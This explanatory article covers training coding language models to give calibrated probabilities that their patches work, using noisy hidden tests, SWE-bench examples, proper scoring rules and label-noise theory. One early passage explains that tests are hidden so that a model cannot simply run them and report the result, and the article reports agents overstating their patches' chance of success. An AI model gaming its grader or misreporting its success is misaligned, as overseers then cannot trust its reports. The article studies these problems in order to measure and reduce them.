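# Learning Calibrated Success Predictions from Noisy Test Results

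## What does it mean to train a model to predict whether its code works?

A language model that writes code can also estimate how likely the code is to work. Calibrated success prediction means training the model until its estimates match how often its code works. For example, about 70% of the solutions it rates 70% likely to work should work. If a team can trust these estimates, it could accept a patch (a proposed change to existing code) rated at 97% with little review and have a person check one rated at 40%.

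Without such training, models' predictions are far from accurate. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had AI agents estimate the chance of success on 100 programming tasks. Agents built on GPT-5.2-Codex reviewed finished patches by the same model and estimated a 73% chance of success on average, but only 35% of the patches passed the tests.

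Training a model to close that gap takes more graded outcomes than people could produce by reading patches, so the grades come from automatic tests.

1. The model receives a task, such as a bug report together with the code it concerns.
2. The model writes a solution and states a probability, say 80%, that the solution works.
3. A test suite that the model has never seen runs on the solution and returns pass or fail.
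4. A scoring rule turns the 80% and the verdict into a penalty, small after a pass and large after a fail.
5. The training algorithm adjusts the model to lower the average penalty over many rounds.

The tests have to stay hidden, because a model that could run them would only need to report the result. Kaddour and colleagues gave their estimating agents read-only access for this reason. Whatever the model learns in training about which code "works" therefore comes through step 3.

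### How a benchmark grades a patch

SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark for coding agents, is an example of step 3. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), each task starts from a real issue that a developer fixed with a pull request (a proposed set of changes to the project) in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The agent gets the text of the issue and the code as it was before the fix. Two sets of tests then grade its patch. The FAIL_TO_PASS tests fail on the old code and pass after the developer's fix, so they check whether the patch resolves the issue. The PASS_TO_PASS tests pass both before and after the fix, so they check whether the patch breaks anything else.

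*Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) states that a patch succeeds only if every test in both sets passes, so a patch that repairs most of the bug fails just like one that repairs none of it. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) point out in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* that SWE-bench runs only the test files that the developer changed in the original pull request. A patch can therefore pass even if it breaks something that another test file in the same project would have caught.

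### Two kinds of test error

A task from the web framework Django shows how wrong code can pass a test. The fix had to give a database password to another program through an environment variable, which accepts only text, so the developer's patch converted the password to text first. The hidden test used only a password that was already text. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, found 25 patches that pass this test without the conversion but fail when the password is stored as a number.

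The opposite error occurs in a task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The task was to make pylint's diagram generator read type hints, which are notes in the code on what kind of value a variable holds. The developer's fix happened to add a helper function called `get_annotation`. The hidden tests import that function by name, but the task description never mentions it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that many valid solutions therefore fail with an import error, before any test checks what the code does.

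The following symbols describe these errors and the predictions that they affect.

| Symbol | Name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| y | True correctness | 1 if the code does what the task asks, 0 if not; usually unobserved |
| z | Test verdict | 1 if the code passes the hidden tests, 0 if it fails |
| α | False-pass rate | P(z=1 given y=0), the probability that wrong code passes |
| β | False-fail rate | P(z=0 given y=1), the probability that correct code fails |
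| J | Informativeness | 1 − α − β |
| p | Success probability | The probability that y=1, given what the predictor can see |
| q | Pass probability | The probability that z=1, given the same information |

The Django patches have y=0 and z=1, and a valid pylint fix without the helper has y=1 and z=0. J is the pass rate of correct code, 1 − β, minus the pass rate of wrong code, α. With perfect tests, J is 1. When J is 0, wrong code passes as often as correct code, so the verdict carries no information about correctness.

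The running example is a test suite with α = 0.10 and β = 0.20, so J = 0.70. Out of 100 wrong solutions, 10 pass, and out of 100 correct ones, 80 pass. These round numbers keep the arithmetic easy, but error rates measured in audits of real suites vary widely.

The share of passing solutions that are wrong differs from α because it also depends on how many of the solutions are correct. Suppose the example suite grades 200 solutions, half of them correct. Then 80 correct and 10 wrong solutions pass, so 11% of the passes are wrong. If the same suite, with the same α, grades 200 solutions of which only 40 are correct, then 32 correct and 16 wrong solutions pass, so a third of the passes are wrong.

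The probabilities p and q depend on the predictor's information. On one task that Kaddour and colleagues used, an agent given only the issue and the existing code estimated a 45% chance of success. An agent given the finished patch estimated 82%, but the patch failed. Two predictors can both be calibrated and still give different probabilities for the same task, because one has more information.

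### What counts as correct

This still leaves the definition of y open. "The code does what the task asks" could mean that the code meets the written request, that it does what the developers wanted but didn't write down, or that a maintainer (someone who decides what goes into the project) would merge it. The choice of definition changes α and β even though the tests and the code stay the same.

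For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), the evaluation group METR had four maintainers from three projects review 296 AI-written patches. About half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged, even after METR adjusted for noise in the maintainers' decisions. Some of the rejected patches were wrong on any definition, because they didn't fix the issue or broke other code. Others may well meet the written request, but were rejected for code quality because they were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. If y means "would be merged", each patch in this second group is a false pass, and α is much higher than if y means "meets the request".

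β moves too. In a task from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, the issue reports that the software ignores a certain setting. The hidden test demands a deprecation warning with one exact wording, which the developers settled on in a discussion that the agent never sees. OpenAI counts this as a test that unfairly rejects valid solutions, which is right if the standard is the written request. If the standard is what the developers had decided to do, a patch without any warning is simply wrong, and the test is right to fail it. Even the Django example depends on a reading of this kind, since someone has to hold that a correct patch must cope with passwords that aren't text.

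The merge standard is closer to what a software team cares about, but it is a noisy target. The same maintainers reviewed 47 human-written patches that their projects had merged years before, and accepted only 68% of them. From here on, y refers to the task as asked, unless the text says otherwise. Anyone who measures α and β also has to choose a definition explicitly, because error rates measured under one definition can't correct predictions meant for another.

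### Calibration

A predictor is calibrated if its stated probabilities match frequencies, so 70% of the cases it puts at 70% turn out true. A claim that a predictor is calibrated must also specify the outcome, because it can be calibrated to z, the test verdict, but not to y, whether the code works.

Kaddour and colleagues call the 35% in their experiment the "true success probability", but it is a pass rate, so they directly measured overconfidence about passing the tests (z). Their finding very likely carries over to correctness (y). If 73% of the patches had been correct while 35% passed, the tests would have had to fail at least 38 of every 73 correct patches, which makes β at least 0.52. Test errors alone could explain a smaller gap, such as ten points.

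Calibration alone is also a weak requirement. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) compares two code-review agents. Agent A gives every submission a 70% chance of being correct, while Agent B gives correct submissions 95% and incorrect ones 30%. If 70% of submissions are correct, Agent A is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide which submissions to check. Agent B completely separates correct submissions from incorrect ones, though it is less well calibrated, because all the submissions it rates at 95% are correct and all those it rates at 30% are incorrect. Statisticians therefore look for sharpness as well as calibration. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines sharpness as how concentrated the forecasts are. For a yes-or-no event, a sharp forecast is close to 0 or 1.

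### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule assigns a number to a stated probability once the outcome is known. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) treats this number as a penalty, so lower is better, while Gneiting and Raftery use the opposite sign. A rule is proper if a forecaster who believes the probability is f cannot lower their expected penalty by stating a different probability, and strictly proper if stating any other probability would raise it.

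The best-known example is the Brier score, which the paper by Brier introduced in 1950. It is the squared difference between the stated probability r and the outcome, which is 0 or 1. Suppose the outcome is 1 with true frequency f. The penalty is then (1 − r)² with probability f and r² with probability 1 − f, so the average penalty is

f(1 − r)² + (1 − f)r² = r² − 2fr + f = (r − f)² + f(1 − f).

The term f(1 − f) doesn't depend on r, so changing r can't reduce it. The term (r − f)² is zero when r = f and positive otherwise, so only stating the true frequency minimizes the average penalty. With f = 0.7, the average penalty is 0.21 for a forecaster who says 70%, 0.25 for one who says 90%, and 0.30 for one who says 100%.

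The Brier score also rewards sharpness. In the code-review example, Agent A averages 0.21 and Agent B about 0.03. Lower is better, so B scores far better despite its worse calibration.

The logarithmic score is −log r if the event happens and −log(1 − r) if it doesn't. Its average, −f log r − (1 − f) log(1 − r), is also lowest at r = f. In practice, the two scores differ in how heavily they penalize confident mistakes. A forecaster who says 99% and turns out wrong gets a penalty of 0.98 under the Brier score, close to its maximum of 1. Under the logarithmic score (with natural logarithms), the penalty is 4.6, and it grows without limit as the stated probability approaches 100%.

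Plausible-looking rules can fail the test. Suppose the penalty is the unsquared distance between r and the outcome. The average penalty is then f(1 − r) + (1 − f)r, a straight line in r that is lowest at r = 1 for any f above one half. A model trained on this penalty would learn to predict 100% whenever success is more likely than not. Gneiting and Raftery identify the same fault in the linear score, which is improper "despite its intuitive appeal".

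In all of these formulas, f is the frequency of whichever outcome enters the score. The best statement is therefore p if the score uses y and q if it uses z, and the scoring rule cannot distinguish between the two.

### ConfTuner, a worked case

Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, apply the Brier score to confidence that a language model states in words. The difficulty is that such a model doesn't output a probability as a number. It produces text piece by piece, and at each position it spreads weight over the possible next pieces. ConfTuner has the model answer a question and then start a line with "Confidence:". At that position the method reads off the weights w₀ to w₁₀₀ that the model gives to the numbers 0 to 100, and rescales them to add up to 1. If the grade for the answer is o (1 for right, 0 for wrong), the loss is

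w₀(o − 0)² + w₁(o − 0.01)² + … + w₁₀₀(o − 1)².

This loss is the Brier score averaged over the confidence levels that the model might have stated. The expected loss is linear in the weights, so it is lowest when all the weight is on a single number. The algebra above shows that this is the number nearest to the true frequency, which is 67 for an answer with a 0.667 chance of being right.

The loss treats each answer as fixed and scores only the model's confidence in it. Other methods, such as the Brier-type rewards in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026), train for both correct answers and calibrated confidence. Each question needs one graded answer, and about 2,000 questions were enough. The training data doesn't need a "correct" confidence level for each answer, because the model learns success frequencies from many grades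 of 0 or 1.

Li and colleagues measured calibration by sorting answers into ten bins by stated confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins. On HotpotQA, a set of multi-step questions, the average gap for the model Llama-3.1-8B fell from 0.48 to 0.04. For Qwen2.5-7B it fell only from 0.63 to 0.42, which is still very poor. The proof shows where the loss is lowest, but a given training run may stop well short of that point.

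The ConfTuner experiments trained on question answering rather than code, and their grades could also be wrong. On HotpotQA, another language model, GPT-4o, judged whether each answer was right. ConfTuner's loss therefore treated a verdict z as the true outcome. GPT-4o took the place of the hidden tests, and its error rates took the place of α and β.

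## What does a predictor that matches test results say about true correctness?

Suppose the training works perfectly, so that the model outputs the exact probability q that each solution will pass the hidden tests. A user will naturally read q as p, the probability that the code is correct. If the test errors follow a simple enough pattern, a short formula gives the size of the user's error.

### From success probability to pass probability

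A solution can pass in two ways. It can be correct and escape a false fail, which has probability p(1 − β), or it can be wrong and slip through, which has probability (1 − p)α. By the law of total probability, the pass probability is the sum:

q = (1 − β)p + α(1 − p) = α + (1 − α − β)p = α + J·p.

This derivation assumes that α and β don't depend on anything the predictor can see. For example, a wrong solution to an easy task must be as likely to pass as a wrong solution to a hard one. This is called class-conditional noise because the error rate depends only on whether the solution is correct. Real test suites don't fit this assumption well, since some tasks have much weaker tests than others, but it isolates the part of the problem that would remain even if every task had equally strong tests.

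Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, prove the same formula for yes-or-no labels in general. They write ρ− for the false-pass rate, which is α here, and ρ+ for the false-fail rate, which is β here. They use α and β instead for the share of passing solutions that are wrong and the share of failing solutions that are correct, which both change with the mix of correct and wrong solutions.

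For the running example (α = 0.10, β = 0.20, J = 0.70), the formula gives these values:

| Chance that the code is correct (p) | Chance that it passes (q) | Error from reading q as p |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | +0.10 |
| 0.2 | 0.24 | +0.04 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | −0.05 |
| 0.9 | 0.73 | −0.17 |
| 1 | 0.80 | −0.20 |

The stated probability always lies between α and 1 − β, here 10% and 80%. Code that is certainly correct still has a 20% chance of failing the tests, so a perfect predictor of test results gives it only an 80% chance of passing. If a team accepts patches with little review only when they are rated at least 97%, no patch will qualify, however good it is.

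Anyone who knows α and β can invert the formula to get p = (q − α)/J, which converts a stated 73% into a 90% chance of being correct.

This also holds for an imperfect predictor, as long as it is calibrated to z. Of the solutions to which it gives 73%, 73% pass by definition, so 90% are correct if the error rates are the same in this group as elsewhere. In *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, Hanada and Futami (2026) state this group version for people who sometimes make mistakes when labeling medical images or crowdsourced data. They point out that more examples generally leave the bias intact. The same is true for code. With a million graded solutions, the group that is 90% correct still passes 73% of the time, and the extra data only makes the estimate of that pass rate more precise.

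### Where the two numbers agree

Subtracting p from the formula gives the error directly:

q − p = α − (α + β)p.

The difference between the pass rate and the true rate of correctness is zero at p = α/(α + β), which is one third in the running example, because the two kinds of test error cancel. If 100 of 300 solutions are correct, 20 correct ones fail and 20 wrong ones pass, so the number of passes equals the number of correct solutions.

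When the true chance of success is below one third, the predictor is overconfident about correctness because false passes outnumber false fails. Above one third, it is underconfident. The ratio of α to β determines the crossing point, where overconfidence turns into underconfidence, and their sum determines how fast the error grows on either side. If the tests never fail correct code (β = 0), the crossing point is p = 1, and the predictor overstates every chance of success below one. If they never pass wrong code (α = 0), it understates every chance above zero. If the two error rates are equal, the crossing point is one half.

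The direction of the average error therefore depends on how hard the tasks are. If half of all solutions are correct, the running example's predictor gives an average prediction of 45%, which is too low; if a fifth are correct, the average is 24%, which is too high. If exactly a third are correct, the average is right, but nearly all of the individual predictions may be wrong. For example, with 100 solutions that are certainly correct and 200 that are certainly wrong, it predicts 80% for each solution in the first group and 10% for each in the second, which averages to 33%. Someone who compared only the overall average with a careful human review would not notice these errors.

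### The ranking survives

If J is positive, a higher p means a higher q, so a team with time to check only the ten riskiest patches out of a hundred would pick the same ten using either number. If J is zero, q equals α for every solution and cannot be used to rank them. If J is negative, meaning the suite passes wrong code more often than correct code, the ranking reverses.

A standard measure of ranking is the area under the ROC curve, or AUC. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct solution gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A perfect ranker scores 1 and coin-flipping scores 0.5. Let a be the share of passing solutions that are wrong and b the share of failing solutions that are correct (the quantities that Menon and colleagues call α and β). Their result is then

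AUC against the tests = ½ + (1 − a − b)(AUC against the truth − ½).

Test errors pull every ranker's AUC towards one half by the same factor, so the ranker with the best AUC against the tests also has the best AUC against the truth. In the running example with half of the solutions correct, a is 0.11 and b is 0.18, so a ranker with a true AUC of 0.90 would get only 0.78 against the tests, and even a perfect ranker would get no more than 0.85. If a fifth of the solutions are correct, a true AUC of 0.90 becomes 0.75 against the tests. A fair comparison of two rankers therefore has to use the same set of solutions.

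The shrinkage also means that a gap in AUC measured against the tests understates the gap against the truth. A ranker that falls 0.05 short of the best possible AUC against the tests falls 0.07 short against the truth. To get as close to the best true ranking as a model trained on true labels, a model trained on noisy test results has to get closer to the best test ranking, which generally takes more data.

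Menon and colleagues tested how much label noise hurts ranking. They flipped training labels at random in several standard datasets, 100 times for each setting, and measured the results on clean test data. Under heavy noise, with a false-fail rate of 0.2 and a false-pass rate of 0.4, the AUC fell from 0.975 to 0.951 on a spam-detection dataset and from 0.991 to 0.988 on telling handwritten 3s from 8s.

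### The cut-off moves

Yes-or-no decisions fare worse than rankings. A user who wants to accept code that is "more likely right than wrong" needs p above one half. Putting p = ½ into the formula gives the matching cut-off for q:

α + J/2 = (1 + α − β)/2.

In the running example, a solution with a 50% chance of being correct has a 45% chance of passing the tests, and one with a 47% chance of passing has a 53% chance of being correct. A user who rejects every solution with less than a 50% chance of passing will therefore reject some that are more likely correct than not, those with p between 0.50 and 0.57. This mistake is fairly mild because their chance of being correct is still close to 50%.

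Unequal error rates cause larger errors. If a lax test suite has α = 0.40 and β = 0.05, the right cut-off is 0.675, and a solution with a 60% chance of passing has only a 36% chance of being correct. The same rule gives other cut-offs. In the running example, a team that wants p above 0.97 should accept any solution with q above 0.78.

When the two error rates are equal, the cut-off stays at one half, so it can be set without knowing them. Menon and colleagues show that when the rates are unequal, the average is the only cut-off that can be used without knowing them. A solution is more likely than average to be correct exactly when it is more likely than average to pass. This is enough to sort patches into a better and a worse group, but not to tell whether patches in the better group are likely to be correct.

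Knowing the exact rates doesn't undo all the harm, because the model still has to learn q from noisier data. On the spam dataset, with the same heavy noise as before, a classifier with the correctly shifted cut-off had an error rate of 10.3%, compared with 6.5% for one trained on clean labels. On the handwritten digits, the error rate rose only from 3.6% to 4.1%.

### Accuracy can hide the error

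Much of the research on noisy labels judges a model by its accuracy, the share of cases it classifies correctly. Olmin and Lindsten (2022), in *Robustness and Reliability When Training With Noisy Labels*, show why this can mislead. They study a model that has learned the probabilities of the noisy labels exactly, as strictly proper scoring rules encourage it to do, and prove three things about it:

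- It has the same decision boundaries as the true probabilities, so it is just as accurate (proposition 3.1).
- Its predictions are more uncertain on average, as measured by entropy, which is highest when all answers are equally likely (proposition 3.2).
- It is not calibrated to the true labels (proposition 3.3).

The proof of the third result uses the fact that the noise only lowers the stated probability of whichever answer is most likely. These errors all have the same sign, so pooling cases with the same stated probability can't cancel them.

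Their noise model assumes that, with two classes, a label flips with the same probability whichever class it belongs to, so α = β, though this rate may vary from one input to the next. There is no reason to expect tests to have equal error rates, and unequal rates change some of these conclusions. The decision boundary moves, as the 0.45 cut-off shows, so the noise can reduce accuracy. Uncertainty also doesn't always rise. If every solution has p = 0.5, the running example's predictor gives 45%, which is slightly less uncertain than the true probability. When p is between the crossing point and one half, the predictor is overconfident in the answer it favors. At p = 0.40, it gives a 62% chance that the code is wrong, when the true chance is 60%. Calibration still fails, though. Under class-conditional noise, each value of q corresponds to a single p, so a predictor that outputs q is calibrated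 to true correctness only if every solution is at the crossing point.

As a demonstration, Olmin and Lindsten trained two small neural networks to tell apart two rings of points, one inside the other. One network learned from 5,000 clean labels, and the other from labels that each had a 20% chance of being flipped. On clean test points, the first was right 99.2% of the time and the second 98.4%. By the formula, a perfect predictor of the noisy labels would never give either ring a probability above 80%. The second network was clearly less certain than the first, although they show this with a map of its predicted probabilities, not a calibration score.

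Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, measured the same effect in Laya, a language model that picks one of several options, such as the department that should handle a support ticket. They replaced some of its training labels with random wrong ones and tested it on 1,065 items with unaltered labels.

| Share of wrong training labels | Change in accuracy (points) | Average confidence minus accuracy (points) |
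|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | +6.6 |
| 10% | −0.2 | −4.6 |
| 20% | −3.4 | −12.3 |
| 40% | −8.7 | −24.3 |

When 10% of the labels were wrong, accuracy hardly changed, but the model went from overconfident to underconfident, a swing of 11 points. This roughly matches theory, since flipping 10% of the labels lowers the ideal confidence by up to 10 points. At some noise level below 10%, the noise should roughly cancel the model's original overconfidence, and the model would look well calibrated by accident. The exact figures are somewhat uncertain because each noisy setting had only one training run and language models wrote all the data.

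Khan and Misri also replaced 20% of the labels with the wrong answer that the model most easily confuses with the right one. Accuracy fell by 7.4 points, more than twice the loss from random replacements. Accuracy is robust to noise spread evenly over the wrong answers, but much less robust to noise concentrated on particular ones.

These results describe the optimum that training approaches, but a real model can fall short of it or overfit. In another of Olmin and Lindsten's experiments, a network trained for long enough on handwritten digits memorized nearly all of its training labels, including the wrong ones, and its accuracy on clean data dropped. A code model that memorized individual verdicts could output probabilities well outside the range from α to 1 − β. Losses designed to resist label noise don't solve this problem, because they protect accuracy without guaranteeing calibration.

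### Recalibrating against the wrong labels

A common remedy for poor calibration is to adjust a model's stated probabilities without retraining it, using a held-out set of graded cases. If the grades come from test verdicts, this can make a well-calibrated predictor worse. For example, if a predictor assigns 90% to solutions that are correct 90% of the time, but only 73% of them pass the tests, the adjustment lowers the 90% to 73%. *LWCal* (2026) and Hanada and Futami both warn that standard recalibration methods can fail in this way when the labels contain errors.

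*Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (Tao, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a different setting. Experts often disagree about a case, such as whether a skin lesion is malignant, but datasets usually keep only the majority's answer. The paper instead takes the full spread of expert opinion as the truth, so if 70% of experts would say "malignant", a calibrated model should give "malignant" a probability of 70%.

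In a small artificial dataset, they made one cluster of points ambiguous in this way, with a 70–30 split, and labeled every point in it with the majority answer. They then applied temperature scaling, a popular method that makes all of a model's predictions more or less confident by adjusting a single number. This reduced the average calibration error against the majority labels from 3.25% to 1.11%, but raised the error against the true split from 6.26% to 9.64%. Two other standard methods had the same effect, so anyone who checked the result against the majority labels would have seen an improvement when calibration had actually got worse.

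On real data the damage was milder. On CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small images with about 51 human labels each, temperature scaling with majority labels reduced one image model's true calibration error from 4.97% to 4.29%. The same method fitted to the full spread of labels reduced it to 1.51%. On ChaosNLI, where 100 people judged how one sentence relates to another, one language model's error fell from 27.8% to 10.6% with majority labels and to 3.2% with the full spread. Majority labels still helped, but they missed about four fifths of the improvement that the full spread gave for the image model and about three tenths for the language model. Neither more majority-labeled examples nor more flexible adjustment methods closed the gap.

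Replacing the majority answer with one randomly chosen person's label per image did close the gap, with an error of 1.45%. A single person's label is a noisy grade, but it is right on average, because over many images with a 70–30 split, 70% of such labels match the majority answer and 30% don't. Random noise in the grades is harmless if it averages out to the target. Test verdicts don't average out to the target, since solutions that are 90% likely to be correct have an average verdict of 0.73.

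The errors in the two settings also go in opposite directions. Majority labels make models overconfident because they treat a 70–30 case as certain, while test errors push predictions towards the middle because they make a certain case look like an 80–20 one.

Whether calibrating a model to test results helps depends on how inaccurate its predictions were before. The agents that Kaddour and colleagues tested estimated a 73% chance of success on average, but 35% of their patches passed. If those tests had the running example's error rates, about 36% of the patches would have been correct. Training the agents to match the tests would then remove almost all of their average error, partly because 36% happens to be close to the crossing point. But the agents would still give patches that were certain to be correct an 80% chance of success.

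## How do proper scoring rules behave when tests err more in one direction?

A proper scoring rule is still proper when the tests make mistakes, but the best statement is now the probability of the test verdict. Putting the pass probability q into the earlier Brier formula gives a predictor that states r an expected score of

(r − q)² + q(1 − q).

Reporting the probability of correctness, p, instead of the probability of passing the test, q, raises a predictor's expected loss by (p − q)². Because q − p = α − (α + β)p, this increase depends on which kind of test error is more common.

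### The price of honesty

In the running example, a solution with a 90% chance of being correct passes 73% of the time. A predictor that gives 90% has an expected score of 0.226, against 0.197 for one that gives 73% (lower is better). The difference is (0.90 − 0.73)² = 0.029. The honest prediction of 90% scores better when the solution passes (0.01 against 0.07) but much worse when it fails (0.81 against 0.53), which happens 27% of the time.

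A difference of 0.029 is small compared with the random variation between single verdicts, but training averages over many verdicts. After about 110 solutions of this kind, the average difference is twice its standard error. A run with thousands of graded solutions will push the model towards predicting 73%.

The next table compares three test suites with the same total error, α + β = 0.30. Each cell gives the stated probability with the best expected score and, in brackets, the extra penalty for stating p instead.

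| Test suite | p = 0.1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly false passes (α = 0.25, β = 0.05) | 0.32 (0.048) | 0.60 (0.010) | 0.88 (0.0004) |
| Equal rates (α = β = 0.15) | 0.22 (0.014) | 0.50 (0) | 0.78 (0.014) |
| Mostly false fails (α = 0.05, β = 0.25) | 0.12 (0.0004) | 0.40 (0.010) | 0.68 (0.048) |

When false passes dominate, the scoring rule mainly penalizes correct low predictions, and training raises a correct prediction of 10% to 32%. When false fails dominate, it mainly penalizes correct high predictions. If the two error rates are equal, the penalty is the same at both ends of the scale and zero for a correct prediction of 50%. The false pass rate α therefore matters more for a team whose model mostly writes wrong code, and the false fail rate β matters more if the model mostly writes correct code.

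I wouldn't treat an asymmetric scoring rule as a correction for tests that err more in one direction. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* describes a family of proper rules, some of which penalize slight overconfidence more than slight underconfidence, and others the reverse. Models trained with these rules tended to lean toward the error their rule penalized less. But every strictly proper rule in the family has its optimum at the true frequency of the scored outcome, which here is q. The lean appears because training stops short of that optimum, so it should shrink as training improves. Its size isn't tied to α and β, so it would offset the test errors only by luck.

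 The match would be a coincidence.

The guarantee of a proper scoring rule also holds only if training lowers the average penalty itself. GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning method, samples several statements for the same case, subtracts the group's average score from each score, and divides the result by the spread of scores in the group. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains language models to forecast events and shows that this division can move the optimum away from the true frequency, because the scores may spread more after one outcome than after the other. It leaves the division out. A training run that keeps the division may settle on a probability that is neither p nor q.

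### Brier against logarithmic

The logarithmic score has the same optimum, q, but a different price for honesty. Stating p costs an extra

q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

As p approaches 1, q approaches 1 − β, so the chance of a fail never drops below β. The penalty for a fail, meanwhile, grows without limit. In the running example, the extra penalties are:

| Chance that the code is correct (p) | Chance that it passes (q) | Extra Brier penalty | Extra logarithmic penalty |
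|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.730 | 0.029 | 0.12 |
| 0.99 | 0.793 | 0.039 | 0.45 |
| 0.999 | 0.799 | 0.040 | 0.89 |
| 0.9999 | 0.800 | 0.040 | 1.34 |

As p approaches 1, the Brier penalty levels off at β² = 0.04, but the logarithmic penalty grows by about 0.46 with each further nine (from 0.99 to 0.999, for example), even though the predictor is right to be so confident. If α is above zero, the logarithmic penalty also keeps growing as p approaches 0, even when the predictor is justified in being nearly certain that the code is wrong.

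The Brier and logarithmic scores have the same optimum. During training, however, rare test errors influence the model much more under the logarithmic score, because it penalizes confident mistakes far more heavily. The Brier score is therefore safer when β is unknown, though its final predictions are no more accurate about correctness.

In practice, developers limit the logarithmic penalty. *Rewarding Doubt* (2025), which trains language models to state their confidence, clips the probabilities because the logarithm of zero is undefined. Clipping limits the penalty for honest reports but doesn't remove it. If tests reject correct code 20% of the time, then even with a floor of 1%, the expected penalty for saying 100% about code that is certainly correct is 0.42 higher than for saying 80%.

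A floor can also introduce a small flaw, because the logarithmic score is then no longer proper for every probability, as Ye and colleagues point out. If an outcome has a true frequency of 98% and the floor is 1%, a forecaster receives an average penalty of 0.098 for saying 98% but only 0.092 for saying 100%. This doesn't happen in the running example, where no solution has more than an 80% chance of passing, but it could with a test suite that almost never fails correct code.

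In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on HotpotQA questions, rewarding it for correct answers and adding either a Brier or a logarithmic term for its stated confidence. The Brier version reached 62.1% accuracy with an average calibration gap of 0.03, and the logarithmic version reached 59.5% with a gap of 0.07. Their grader required an exact text match, which presumably fails some correct answers that are worded differently, so β was probably above zero. The result fits the argument above but is weak evidence for it, because the reward also influenced which answers the model gave.

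### Less reward for telling solutions apart

Test errors also weaken the incentive to distinguish likely successes from likely failures. Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, shows that the expected value of any strictly proper score splits into three parts:

expected score = uncertainty − resolution + reliability.

Uncertainty is the score a forecaster gets by always stating the overall average. Resolution is the improvement available from separating cases with different chances. Reliability is the penalty for stating numbers that don't match the frequencies, so a calibrated forecaster has a reliability term of zero.

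For the Brier score, resolution is the variance of the outcome's probability across the forecaster's different statements. If a predictor can distinguish every value of p, its resolution against the truth is the variance of p. Against the tests it is the variance of q, and since q = α + J·p,

Var(q) = J² Var(p).

In the running example, J² = 0.49, so the reward for discrimination falls by about half. The reduction depends only on the sum of the error rates, α + β, so a suite with mostly false passes weakens the reward as much as one with mostly false fails if their sums are equal.

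Suppose half of the solutions have a 90% chance of being correct and half have a 10% chance. Scored against the truth, a predictor that gives each solution its actual chance has an average Brier score of 0.09, and one that always predicts 50% has an average of 0.25, so distinguishing the two groups lowers the average by 0.16. Scored against the tests, the best predictor that distinguishes the groups predicts 73% and 17% and averages 0.169, while the best constant prediction, 45%, averages 0.248, so distinguishing them lowers the average by only 0.078.

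The random variation in individual verdicts hardly shrinks, so the smaller reward for discrimination is harder to detect. The better predictor's lead reaches twice its standard error after about 9 solutions graded against the truth, but only after about 35 graded by the tests. Switching to the logarithmic score doesn't help, because the reward for discrimination in this example still falls to 46% of its former size.

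The reward for fine distinctions shrinks by the same share, but it is small to begin with. If half of the solutions have an 85% chance of being correct and half have a 95% chance, telling them apart improves the score by 0.0025 when predictions are scored against the truth and by 0.0012 when they are scored against the tests. Against the tests, a predictor that states 85% and 95% has an average score of 0.225, where lower is better. One that states 73% for every solution scores better, at 0.197, even though it doesn't distinguish between solutions. Bröcker's decomposition allows for this because poor reliability can outweigh better resolution.

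One remedy is to raise J by choosing tasks that are easier to grade. Damani and colleagues found that errors by the automatic grader could make training on mathematics problems unstable, so they kept only problems with numerical answers. For code, the equivalent would be to train on tasks with unusually good tests, though the model would then learn less about other tasks.

### Losses that resist noise

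Researchers have also designed losses whose optimum doesn't move when labels are wrong. The best known are the symmetric losses. *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks* (Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry, 2017) defines a loss as symmetric if, for any statement r, the penalties for the two outcomes add up to the same constant C. The mean absolute error, the unsquared distance |r − z| from the first section, is symmetric because its two penalties, 1 − r and r, add up to 1.

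If a symmetric loss gives a penalty L with the true label, it gives C − L with the wrong one. When both error rates equal η, the average penalty is therefore

(1 − η)L + η(C − L) = (1 − 2η)L + ηC.

The noise rescales L and adds a constant, so whatever minimizes L also minimizes this expression as long as η is below one half. Finding that minimizer doesn't require knowing η.

The trouble is where the optimum lies. Write ℓ(r) for the penalty when the code is correct. With true labels, the average penalty is

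pℓ(r) + (1 − p)(C − ℓ(r)) = (2p − 1)ℓ(r) + (1 − p)C.

The noise doesn't change the best r because the best r depends only on the sign of 2p − 1, that is, on whether p is above one half. Under the mean absolute error, the best r is 100% whether a solution has a 51% or a 99% chance of being correct. Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama (2019), in *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels*, prove that symmetric losses in general can't recover the probability from the optimum.

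Unequal error rates also shift the threshold at which the model's answer switches from 0% to 100%. The model now says 100% when q exceeds one half, which happens above p = 0.57 in the running example. For the earlier lax suite (α = 0.40, β = 0.05), the threshold is p = 0.18, so the model would say 100% for some code that is probably wrong. Ghosh and colleagues extend their guarantee to unequal rates, but only if the best possible penalty on true labels is zero, which requires a predictor that can tell correct code from wrong code with certainty. They call this condition restrictive, although they report that symmetric losses performed well in experiments that violated it.

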